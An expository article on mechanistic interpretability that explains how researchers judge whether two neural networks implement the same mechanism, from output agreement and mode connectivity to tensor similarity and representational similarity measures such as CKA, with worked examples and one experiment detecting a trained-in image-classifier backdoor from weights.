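# Criteria for judging that two neural networks implement the same mechanism

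## What does it mean to say that two networks share a mechanism?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network arrives at its answers. Most studies examine a single trained network. Their findings matter more if they hold for other networks, and to check that, researchers need a rule for deciding when two networks work in the same way. Researchers use several such rules, and the same pair of networks can pass one and fail another.

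### Layers, activations, features and circuits

A neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces a new list, which becomes the input of the next layer. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write this as f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_2 ∘ f_1 in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, where f_1 acts on the input first and f_L produces the output. Each number in the list a layer produces is the activation of one neuron, or unit. A layer's weights are the numbers that set how strongly each neuron influences the neurons after it.

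Training usually starts from random weights, here called the seed, and adjusts them until the outputs are good. Two runs with the same design and data but different seeds produce networks with different weights that often perform about equally well.

A researcher feeds a network N inputs and records the activations of one layer's D neurons for each input. The resulting table, with N rows and D columns, is the layer's representation of those inputs. A single column, which holds one neuron's activations, is sometimes easy to interpret. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes an image-recognition network in which some neurons respond to curves at one particular angle. But another neuron in that network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, so the paper defines a feature as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a weighted combination of one or more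 neurons. It defines a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Work on language models more often builds circuits out of larger components such as attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from one position in a text to another. In either case, the circuit is the subset of the network that produces a given behaviour.

A network's mechanism for a given behaviour consists of the internal variables that produce the behaviour and the causal steps that link them. An algorithm describes a mechanism as steps on named variables, without specifying which parts of the network carry them out. A network that carries out these steps implements the algorithm.

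### Two ways to add three numbers

Two very small programs make the difference between behaviour and mechanism concrete. Both take three numbers a, b and c and return their sum.

- P computes s = a + b, and then s + c.
- Q computes t = b + c, and then a + t.

On the input (1, 2, 3), P computes the intermediate value s = 3 and Q computes t = 5, and both return 6. Since (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c), we can't distinguish P from Q by their inputs and outputs alone.

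We can tell P and Q apart by intervening on them. If we run both on (1, 2, 3), freeze their intermediate values, and then change c from 3 to 10, P still returns the correct answer, 13, because s = 3 doesn't depend on c. Q returns 6 because t = 5 was computed from the old value of c. Changing a from 1 to 8 instead has the reverse effect, since s depends on a and t doesn't. P and Q therefore have different internal variables, and the difference matters for predicting what happens when part of the system breaks or someone edits it.

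Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, introduced P as a hypothesis about how a network might add. The choice between P and Q also arises for real networks. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10, then investigated which pair it sums first. The candidate algorithms are easy to list for a task this simple, though they note that the full list is infinite for any task, since one can always add useless steps to a working algorithm.

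### From the same outputs to the same weights

P and Q are the same at one level of description and different at another. The table lists five levels, from coarse to fine. For each level, the last column gives two adding networks that match at that level but differ at the next finer one.

| What must match | What the standard ignores | Two networks that match here but not one level down |
|---|---|---|
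| Outputs | Everything inside the network | One runs P, the other runs Q |
| Algorithm | Which parts carry out the steps, and how they encode the values | Both run P; one stores s as a single number, the other has a separate neuron for every possible value of s |
| Representation, up to a change of coordinates | The choice of axes | Both run P; in one, two neurons hold s and c, in the other, two neurons hold mixtures of s and c |
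| Units | The order of the neurons | Both run P; one has its neurons in the order s, c and the other in the order c, s |
| Weights | Nothing | None |

Here is an example of the middle level. Suppose a network for P has a middle layer of two neurons that hold s and c. In another network, the two neurons hold a rotation of those values, u = 0.6s + 0.8c and v = −0.8s + 0.6c. On (1, 2, 3), the first network's neurons hold 3 and 3, and the rotated network's hold 4.2 and −0.6. Neither 4.2 nor −0.6 means anything alone, but the next layer can still compute s + c as 1.4u − 0.2v, which is 6. A researcher can also recover s as 0.6u − 0.8v, so the feature is still there, along a direction that mixes the two neurons. However, no rotation or other change of coordinates can turn P into Q, because it would have to send one point to two different places. P's middle layer holds (3, 3) for both (1, 2, 3) and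 (2, 1, 3), while a layer that holds Q's a and t has (1, 5) for the first input and (2, 4) for the second.

Agreement at one of the five levels does not always imply agreement at all the coarser ones. Suppose two networks have identical activations, neuron for neuron, at a middle layer that holds a, c, s and t. One network then computes s + c and the other computes a + t, so one runs P and the other runs Q. Comparing activations at that layer misses the difference because it leaves out what the later layers do with them.

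### Every standard ignores something

The least controversial difference to ignore is the order of neurons within a hidden layer. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* that swapping any two units in a hidden layer, and adjusting the weights to match, leaves the network's function unchanged. A criterion that required identical weights would therefore assign different mechanisms to networks that differ only in the order of their neurons.

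Klabunde and colleagues define two representations as equivalent if some transformation from an agreed group turns one into the other. The group might contain only reorderings, all rotations and reflections, or all invertible linear transformations, which can also stretch and skew. They report a dispute about how many transformations to allow. Some researchers would allow every invertible linear transformation, because a linear layer that follows could undo it. Critics answer that this is far too lenient when neurons outnumber test inputs. With 500 neurons and 100 inputs, even unrelated representations will match perfectly, provided that in each one no input's activations are a weighted sum of the other inputs' activations. Rotations can also matter, because some word representations have axes with a fixed meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright", and a rotation destroys the alignment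 that made them readable.

Neuroscientists also have to choose which differences to ignore. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) lists rotation, scaling and permutation as changes that alter how individual neurons behave without altering the algorithm. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) applies the idea to language models and proposes that models trained from two different seeds learn the same features, up to a rotation. Without the rotation, their feature directions disagree. Whether the two models "have the same features" therefore depends partly on the models and partly on whether we ignore differences that a rotation can remove.

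The problem also arises for algorithms. A program that finds a + b by starting at a and counting up b times, and then adds c, is P when described by its partial sums but a different algorithm when described step by step. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use "interpretation" for an algorithm at a chosen level of abstraction, and argue that defining algorithms without such a level leads to pathological definitions of equivalence.

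Researchers often make these choices without saying so. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that anyone who studies a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treats seed-specific details as noise. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tries to make the choice explicit by proposing five respects in which circuits in two models might correspond: what they do, where they sit, when they appear in training, how they interact with other components, and which region of weight space they occupy. He tested this on attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token (a word or piece of a word), using nine seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. In nearly all of the models, these heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied much more than their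 timing. Whether two seeds have the same circuit therefore depends on which kinds of correspondence count.

### Equivalence and similarity

Some standards give a yes or a no, and others give a number. A yes-or-no standard should be an equivalence relation, which means it is reflexive (every network is equivalent to itself), symmetric (if A is equivalent to B, then B is equivalent to A), and transitive (if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C). A relation with these properties sorts all networks into classes that don't overlap. It makes sense to speak of *the* mechanism that a set of networks shares only if networks can be sorted this way.

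A standard that ignores a group of transformations is automatically reflexive, symmetric and transitive. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) lists what a group must contain. It includes the transformation that changes nothing, which makes the relation reflexive. It includes the inverse of each of its transformations, which makes the relation symmetric. It also includes the result of applying any two of its transformations in a row, which makes the relation transitive.

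Two separately trained networks practically never match exactly, so in most experiments researchers report a similarity score and call two networks alike if the score clears a threshold. Likeness defined this way may not be transitive. Suppose the score is the cosine of the angle between two networks' activation patterns, and the threshold is 0.8. If network B lies 30 degrees from A, and C lies another 30 degrees further in the same direction, then A and B are alike and so are B and C, since each pair scores about 0.87, but A and C are not, since they score 0.5.

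| Pair | Angle | Score | Above 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30° | 0.87 | yes |
| B and C | 30° | 0.87 | yes |
| A and C | 60° | 0.50 | no |

Network B can be judged to share a mechanism with both A and C even though A and C do not share one with each other. A researcher who compares each new network only with the previous one could therefore accept a long series of "same mechanism" judgments in which the first and last networks have little in common.

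This score also violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. If dissimilarity is measured as 1 minus the score, the two short steps from A to C add up to about 0.27, while the direct distance is 0.50. Williams and colleagues show that several widely used measures, including centered kernel alignment (CKA), have this flaw, and that scores from linear regression need not even be symmetric. They fix the flaw for one family of measures by converting the score into an angle. In the example, the two 30-degree steps then add up to the direct angle of 60 degrees. Similarity is still not transitive, because A and C fail a cut-off of 40 degrees even though both steps between them pass. Only a distance of exactly zero behaves like an equivalence relation.

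### Why the definition matters

How we judge whether two networks share a mechanism matters because one network usually admits more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found several incompatible circuits and algorithms that passed the usual tests perfectly on a single tiny network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this non-identifiability, the statistical term for when several incompatible explanations fit a system equally well.

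A natural response is to look for repetition. Olah and colleagues had already conjectured that analogous features and circuits form across models, and if one of the competing explanations keeps turning up in independently trained networks, it looks less like an accident. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make the search for what stays constant across seeds and implementations one of their principles for inferring mechanisms. Bali and colleagues give a medical reason for it. A circuit from a model trained on data about a disease should not pass for an account of the disease unless it shows up consistently across seeds. (A related practice reruns the analysis method from different seeds on one fixed network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) treats agreement between such runs as "suggestive" of having found the right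 objects, while doubting that a single correct set exists. That tests the method's stability, and it involves no second network.)

Whether two networks share a mechanism depends on which differences between them count. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared language models that differ only in seed and are almost equally accurate at working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. At a success threshold of 0.95, some of the models need two attention heads to carry the answer and others need three, which He and colleagues count as a difference in how the models compute. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task and found that circuits from the same model could contain different connections and still do the same computation. They conclude that a structural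 difference is not enough to show a difference in mechanism. This does not refute He and colleagues, because Makou and colleagues only compared circuits within the same network. But it does mean that the number of heads can't establish whether models trained from different seeds run different algorithms or run the same algorithm on different parts.

A criterion is necessary for a shared mechanism if every pair of networks that shares a mechanism passes it, and sufficient if every pair that passes it shares a mechanism. If "mechanism" means the algorithm, equal outputs on the task are necessary, because two networks that both run P must give the same sums, but they are not sufficient, because P and Q also give the same sums. Identical weights in identical architectures are sufficient but not necessary, because a network that runs P still runs P after its neurons are reordered. Failing a necessary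 criterion shows that the mechanisms differ, and passing a sufficient one shows that they are the same. Passing a criterion that is only necessary, or failing one that is only sufficient, leaves the question open.

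## If two networks behave identically, do they share a mechanism?

Two networks can "behave identically" in three increasingly strong senses. They may agree on test data that resembles their training data (in-distribution data), they may also agree on deliberately shifted or altered inputs (out-of-distribution data), or they may agree on every possible input (global functional equivalence). Testing for each stronger kind of agreement reveals some differences in mechanism that tests for the weaker kind miss.

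Two networks can give the same outputs on an entire test set and still compute them differently. For example, networks P and Q are each built to add three numbers, a, b and c, using two hidden neurons that apply the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. P computes ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(c), and Q computes ReLU(a) + ReLU(b + c). Both return the correct sum for positive numbers, so no test set of positive numbers can distinguish them. But on (3, −2, 1), P returns 1 + 1 = 2 and Q returns 3 + 0 = 3.

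### Agreement on test data

Test data can hide such differences. In the best-known demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard evaluation set. McCoy and colleagues also tested them on sentence pairs that swap subject and object. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful copies used syntax,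 while the others did something close to comparing the two sentences' words and ignoring their order.

Equal accuracy is weaker than equal outputs, since two models that are each right 84% of the time can still disagree on 32% of the examples. However, the same problem appears when accuracy is almost perfect. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data equally well:

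- Equal count: the string has as many opening as closing parentheses.
- Nesting: the counts are equal, and at no point in the string have more parentheses closed than opened.

Every training string satisfied both rules, equal counts and nesting, or neither. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of this kind, so any two of them agreed on at least 98%. Li and colleagues then tested the models on 1,000 strings such as ")(", which have equal counts but aren't nested. Most models came close to following one rule or the other. One-layer models never learned the nesting rule, while models with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the training settings and the seed.

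A small third cluster of models classified the shifted strings by their first symbol alone. They can't have done this on ordinary strings, because the first symbol gives the wrong answer for half of the negative examples. Li and colleagues suspect that a circuit left over from early training, which is suppressed on familiar strings, controls the output on unfamiliar ones. If so, even a correct account of how a network handles its test data may not describe how it handles other data.

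Models that follow the same rule on shifted strings can also differ internally. Li and colleagues found two kinds of attention head that track where a string breaks the nesting rule, and models with either kind were more likely to follow that rule. They forced all the heads in each model to attend equally to every earlier position. Accuracy on the shifted strings, scored by the nesting rule, fell in models with one kind of head and rose in models with the other, so the first kind supports the rule and the second interferes with it. On ordinary strings, the same intervention lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, so the difference would barely have shown up on test data.

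### Agreement on altered inputs

A shifted test set reveals a difference only if someone picks the right shift. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, make the choice of shift more systematic. They treat each input as generated from independent factors, such as an object's shape and its background. A unit intervention changes only one factor. A model is invariant to an intervention if its average loss (the measure of error that training minimises) stays the same. They call two models mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of interventions.

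Suppose one model recognises cows by their shape and another by the grass they stand on. If every cow in the test photographs stands on grass, the two models can be equally accurate. But only the first is invariant to a change of background, so the models are mechanistically dissimilar.

Despite its name, this standard is behavioural, and in some ways lenient. It compares which factors affect a model's loss, not how the model uses them. Two models that both depend on shape and ignore background count as similar even if they make different mistakes on unusual shapes. Any two networks that compute the same function have the same loss on every altered dataset, so P and Q count as mechanistically similar. Networks with different invariances must work differently, because the same steps applied to the same inputs would give the same outputs, but networks can share invariances without using the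 same steps.

Lubana and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained networks after adding a box of 3 × 3 pixels to 60% of the training images, with the box's position indicating the class. They then continued training on 2,500 images without boxes, using either ordinary fine-tuning or their own method. The table gives the resulting accuracy on four versions of the test images.

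| Training on clean images | No box | Box in the telltale position | Box in a random position | Box kept, photograph replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Lubana and colleagues' method | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

The two networks are almost equally accurate on images without a box, but the altered images show that the first still relies on the box, even after training on clean data. When the box and the photograph conflict, its predictions match the box. The second network ignores the box, and its accuracy falls to about chance when the photograph no longer matches the label.

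### Do barriers between weights reveal different mechanisms?

Changing one factor at a time is easy with artificial boxes and much harder with natural data. It would therefore help to have a sign of dissimilarity that someone could read from the weights. Lubana and colleagues propose linear mode connectivity. Two trained networks with the same architecture are linearly connected if every weighted average of their weights also performs well. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, define the loss barrier between weights θ_A and θ_B as the largest value, for t between 0 and 1, of

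L(tθ_A + (1 − t)θ_B) − tL(θ_A) − (1 − t)L(θ_B),

where L is the loss. The networks are linearly connected if the barrier is close to zero.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks that are not linearly connected have dissimilar mechanisms. The conjecture applies only if both networks have low loss on the same dataset, both were trained with ordinary gradient-based methods, and the loss barrier between them remains after accounting for the architecture's symmetries.

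A network with a single hidden neuron, which computes u·ReLU(v·x), shows why the last condition is needed. It returns x for any positive x both when v = 4 and u = ¼ and when v = ¼ and u = 4. Halfway between these settings, u and v are both 2.125, and the network returns about 4.5x. So two networks that compute exactly the same function have a barrier between them, which disappears only if we first rescale one of them. In their experiments, Lubana and colleagues correct only for the order of the neurons, and they argue that ordinary training rarely reaches the lopsided solutions that rescaling can produce.

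Their fine-tuning method applies the conjecture by adding a penalty that creates a barrier between the new weights and the original ones. A second term makes the network represent images with and without boxes alike. Without the barrier term, the method worked much less well on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. When 70% of the original training images had a box, accuracy with the box kept and the photograph replaced rose from 21.2% with both terms to 88.9%, so the network still relied on the box. On CIFAR-10 it rose only from 8.6% to 18.6%. Removing the second term instead made little difference, giving 25.5% on CIFAR-100 and 8.3% on CIFAR-10. Creating a barrier can therefore be important for changing what a network relies on, though on CIFAR-10 either term alone was nearly enough.

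None of this proves the conjecture. Lubana and colleagues prove that if two networks with one hidden layer rely on features of different complexity, no reordering of neurons can connect them linearly. The conjecture is the converse, that a barrier implies dissimilarity. The theorem's restriction to features of different complexity also matters. Consider a linear model that predicts w₁ × shape + w₂ × background, on data where both factors always equal the label. The weights (1, 0) use only shape and the weights (0, 1) use only background, yet their average (½, ½) is also perfectly accurate, so the absence of a barrier does not prove similarity.

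Later evidence is mixed, and a review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes the claim as a conjecture. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* reports a supporting result from Juneja and colleagues, who found that sorting McCoy's 100 BERTs by linear connectivity gives almost the same two groups as sorting them by whether they use syntax. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025), however, derives theoretical cases in which linear connectivity fails. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also counts the correct predictions that networks share and finds that the ability to interpolate between weights is only loosely related to functional similarity.

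The conjecture's last condition is also very hard to check for large transformers, the models people care about most. Tran and colleagues retrained whole transformers from different seeds and aligned their weights before averaging them. The networks were linearly connected when trained on small datasets, but not on large ones, including ImageNet for images and WikiText-103 for text. If the conjecture is true and these barriers are real, independently trained large transformers generally have different mechanisms. But Tran and colleagues point out that a failure to connect two networks may just mean the alignment was poor. Nobody has a complete list of the symmetries of a deep transformer, and there is no general way to certify that an alignment is the best one.

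### Agreement on all inputs

No finite number of tests can show that two networks agree on every input, so any such demonstration has to use the weights. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, propose a score called tensor similarity that does this. They begin with three requirements for a good score:

- It depends on the models and not on a sample of data.
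- It stays the same when the weights change in a way that leaves the function unchanged.
- It is cheap enough to compute for large networks.

They doubt that any score can meet all three for today's standard networks, so they use a different kind of network.

Its basic component is the bilinear layer. Where a standard layer would apply a function such as ReLU, a bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. The output is D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)), where L, R and D are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. (They also append a constant 1 to the input x, which allows for linear and constant terms.) Each output is a quadratic polynomial in the inputs, and the coefficient of x_j·x_k is

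A_jk = Σ_h D_h L_hj R_hk,

where h runs over the hidden neurons. The array of these coefficients is the layer's weight tensor. Stacked layers give polynomials of higher degree, with larger tensors. Networks built only from such parts are called tensor networks.

Different tensors can describe the same polynomial. Since x₁x₂ = x₂x₁, only the sum of A₁₂ and A₂₁ affects the output. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues remove this ambiguity by symmetrisation, which replaces both coefficients with their average. The smallest example has one hidden neuron and D = 1.

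| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| L | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| R | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Function | x₁·x₂ | x₂·x₁ |
| Raw tensor (A₁₁, A₁₂, A₂₁, A₂₂) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Symmetrised tensor | (0, ½, ½, 0) | (0, ½, ½, 0) |

No position is nonzero in both raw tensors, so their cosine similarity is 0, the same as for unrelated networks. After symmetrisation the tensors are identical, so their cosine similarity is 1.

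Tensor similarity generalises this cosine:

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩_M / (‖A‖_M · ‖B‖_M).

M determines how much each direction in the space of tensors counts. The simplest M symmetrises both tensors and takes their ordinary inner product. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prefer an M that makes the inner product of the tensors equal to the average inner product of the two networks' outputs on Gaussian random inputs. They can calculate this average from the weights without drawing any inputs. With either choice, the score is 1 if and only if one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. For example, a network that returns a + b + c and one that returns 2(a + b + c) score 1.

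This guarantee holds in full only for a single layer. Symmetrising the tensor of a whole deep network would take too much computation, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues symmetrise each layer separately. Two deep networks that compute the same function can then score less than 1. For example, one bilinear network might multiply four numbers as (x₁x₂)(x₃x₄) and another as (x₁x₃)(x₂x₄). The two networks have no intermediate products in common, and the layer-by-layer calculation gives a score of 0. A low score between deep networks can therefore mean either that they compute different functions or that they compute the same function in different steps.

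### Tests of tensor similarity

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger, into a one-layer bilinear network. They first trained the network to read digits in photographs of house numbers. They then stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the images, relabelled those images as 9, and continued training. The network learned to answer 9 for 96% of the images with a diamond, while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%.

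One experiment compared copies of a network saved before and after a backdoor was added. For each similarity score, Δ is the average similarity between copies from the same period minus the average between copies from different periods. A larger Δ means the score separates the two periods more clearly.

| What the score compares | Δ |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
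| Weight tensors | 0.24 |
| Weight tensors, for the output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Outputs on images with the diamond give the clearest signal, but only someone who already knows the trigger can use them. Tensor similarity needs no images, though its advantage over raw weights is modest here. In a blog post also called *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, the team describes the raw weights as "not a bad baseline". All the copies come from one training run, so their neurons stay in roughly the same order, which favours the raw weights. Raw weights should do far worse between networks trained from different seeds. The team also concedes that picking out the output "9" in advance would be cheating, though one could trace the change to that output from the weights.

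In another experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a one-layer bilinear network to add two numbers modulo 113, using 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Networks trained on this task often show "grokking", in which they first memorise the training pairs and much later suddenly start to get new pairs right. When the researchers used tensor similarity to compare copies of the network saved during training, the copies fell into three blocks, corresponding to the initial network, the memorising network and the final solution. The comparison also showed that the network kept changing after its accuracy on new pairs reached 100%. The frequencies it uses to represent numbers settled only near the end of the 100,000 training steps. Copies that are equally accurate on the test data can therefore still differ as functions.

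Both experiments follow a single network through training. A smaller test included different seeds. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained five tiny networks on each of nine kinds of input to find the second-largest of four numbers, and checked whether tensor similarity tracked the similarity of the outputs. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight kinds of input, but only 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10. That number was never the correct answer, and as a result many of the networks' weights had no effect on real inputs but still affected tensor similarity.

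Whether two networks should have to agree on *all* inputs depends on the purpose of the comparison. Unusual inputs matter to someone looking for backdoors, but they are mostly noise to someone who wants to know whether two models process English in the same way. A commenter on the blog post objected that for a language model, much of the measured dissimilarity would come from behaviour on random strings. A member of the team replied that they considered this desirable, and that M could be adapted to a chosen dataset.

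The main limitation of tensor similarity is that it works only for networks built from multiplications and sums. Most leading models contain other functions, so it does not apply to them.

### When the function determines the weights

For ReLU networks, mathematical results connect the function on all inputs directly to the weights. For example, in a network with one hidden layer, a neuron that adds u·ReLU(w·x + b) to the output is inactive on one side of the boundary w·x + b = 0 and active on the other, so the network's function has a crease along that boundary. The position of the crease determines w and b up to a common factor, and the change in slope across it determines the product of u and w. Someone who knows the function everywhere can therefore find every neuron. They can't determine the order of the neurons or how each neuron's scale is split between its incoming and outgoing weights,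 since doubling w and b and halving u leaves the function unchanged.

The argument requires that no two creases coincide and that the neurons' contributions not cancel in special ways. Almost all choices of weights meet these conditions. In 2020 work that Tran and colleagues cite, Phuong and Lampert obtained a similar result for some deeper ReLU networks whose layers never get wider.

Tran and colleagues prove a corresponding result for attention layers. If two such layers compute the same function on all inputs and their weights meet similar conditions, the layers have the same number of heads. Their weights can differ only in the order of the heads and in linear transformations that cancel out within each head. Fewer transformations cancel in layers with rotary position encoding, a way of representing word order that many current language models use. These results cover a single attention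 layer, not a whole transformer.

Where such a theorem applies, two networks that agree on all inputs share a mechanism. Their weights are the same up to reordering and rescaling, so the steps they carry out are too.

The ReLU theorems compare networks with the same number of layers and the same number of neurons in each. Their conclusion does not hold across architectures. A network with no hidden layer and three weights of 1 adds a, b and c in one step, while a network with a hidden layer can compute the same sum in two. Reordering and rescaling cannot turn the first network into the second, which has more weights, and the first has no intermediate value that could correspond to s or t.

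The conclusion can also fail within one architecture, for the exceptional weights that the theorems exclude. The ReLU versions of P and Q at the start of this section gave different answers for (3, −2, 1) because two hidden neurons can't handle negative numbers. Four hidden neurons can, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for any number z. P's network can use one pair to carry s = a + b and another to carry c, and Q's network can do the same for a and t = b + c. Both networks then return the correct sum for all real numbers. The creases within each pair cancel, so the function is linear and shows no trace of the hidden neurons.

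We can't safely ignore such exceptions, even though a trained network will almost never have weights that cancel exactly. Suppose we change every weight in both networks at random by about a millionth. The creases no longer cancel, so in principle the function determines the weights again. But on inputs of ordinary size, the two networks' outputs still differ by only a few millionths, so telling them apart from their outputs would take very high precision. One network still adds a and b first, while the other adds b and c first, and this difference is obvious from their hidden neurons. For positive inputs, the active ones hold roughly s and c in P's network, and a and t in Q's.

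## If their activations have the same geometry, do they share a mechanism?

P's and Q's hidden neurons are easy to tell apart because each network has only four and we know what each one holds. A layer of a large model has thousands of neurons, and the neurons of two independently trained models don't come in matching order. Researchers therefore often compare the geometry of the activations. They treat each input as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and score how closely the arrangement of points in one network resembles that in the other.

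### Four similarity measures

Suppose two networks process the same N inputs. Let X and Y be their representations, with one row per input and one column per neuron. We subtract each column's mean to centre both sets of points at zero, and write ‖A‖ for the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix A.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, starts with the distance between every pair of inputs within each network. This gives two lists of N(N − 1)/2 distances, and the score is the correlation between the lists:

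RSA(X, Y) = corr(‖x_i − x_j‖, ‖y_i − y_j‖), over all pairs i < j,

where x_i and y_i are the two networks' activations for input i. RSA is really a family of measures. Klabunde and colleagues note that its inventors compared two inputs by correlating their activations across neurons, and that version changes when the axes rotate.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's neurons and a weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible:

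ρ₁ = max corr(Xu, Yv), over all weights u and v.

It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the smaller representation has no dimensions left. The score is the average of the D correlations, (ρ₁ + … + ρ_D)/D.

The Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after turning one set of points to fit the other as well as possible:

d(X, Y) = min ‖XT − Y‖, over all rotations and reflections T.

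A perfect match has distance 0.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). It takes the dot product of every pair of inputs within each network, which gives two N × N tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. The score is the cosine of the angle between these tables, and it simplifies to

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

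It runs from 0 to 1. The four measures ignore different transformations.

| Measure | Reordering the neurons | Rotation or reflection | Enlarging everything equally | Stretching some directions more than others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, with distances | ignored | ignored | ignored | counts |
| CCA | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| Procrustes distance | ignored | ignored | counts | counts |
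| Linear CKA | ignored | ignored | ignored | counts |

Kornblith and colleagues think a similarity measure should count stretching as a difference, partly because stretching affects training. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, at least in linear models. Networks trained from different seeds also tend to share the few directions in which their activations vary most.

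"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested the measures on ten image-recognition networks that differed only in their random seed. For each layer of one network, it looked for the most similar layer in another, counting the layer at the same depth as the correct match. Linear CKA found the correct match 99.3% of the time. CCA found it 1.4% or 10.6% of the time, depending on how the correlations were averaged, though it did much better on transformers. The test shows that CKA can match layers by depth across seeds, but it assumes that layers at the same depth are the most alike, and it doesn't show whether they compute the same thing.

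### A high score can hide a lost variable

Suppose network X represents four inputs as the corners of a square, at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each axis stores one yes-or-no variable. Network Y stores the same variables but scales the second axis by 0.1, so its points are (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1), (−1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1). Y has lost no information, since its next layer can multiply the second axis by 10.

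The three matrices in the formula have zeros off the diagonal. The diagonal of XᵀX is (4, 4), that of YᵀY is (4, 0.04), and that of YᵀX is (4, 0.4). So

CKA = (4² + 0.4²) / (√(4² + 4²) · √(4² + 0.04²)) ≈ 16.16 / 22.63 ≈ 0.714.

If we delete Y's second axis, the 0.4 and the 0.04 become 0, and CKA is 16 / 22.63 ≈ 0.707. The score hardly changes, even though later layers can no longer recover the second variable. RSA has the same problem.

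| Comparison with X | Second axis shrunk to 0.1 | Second axis deleted |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.504 | 0.500 |
| CCA, counting a missing correlation as 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Procrustes distance | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Linear CKA | 0.714 | 0.707 |

Kornblith and colleagues explain this by showing that CKA resembles CCA, except that CKA weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. Y's second axis has a hundredth of the variance of its first, so CKA gives it little weight. CCA weights both axes equally and so clearly detects the deletion, but it would give just as much weight to a direction that held only noise.

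Real networks show the same effect. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest. These components are the layer's directions of variation, ranked by size. They checked at what point each measure showed more dissimilarity than a baseline level. They also trained a simple classifier, or probe, on what was left. Its accuracy started at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

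| Measure | Components deleted before the measure detects it | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| A weighted version of CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

*Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeats the test on an image-recognition network, using the difference between two seeds as the baseline, and puts CKA's threshold at 99%. In *Geometric Stability* (2026), CKA between a representation and a copy reduced to its 300 largest components is 0.972 for vision and 0.993 for language. Such high scores are appropriate if the discarded components are noise, but if a later layer uses one of them, the copy lacks part of the mechanism despite its high score.

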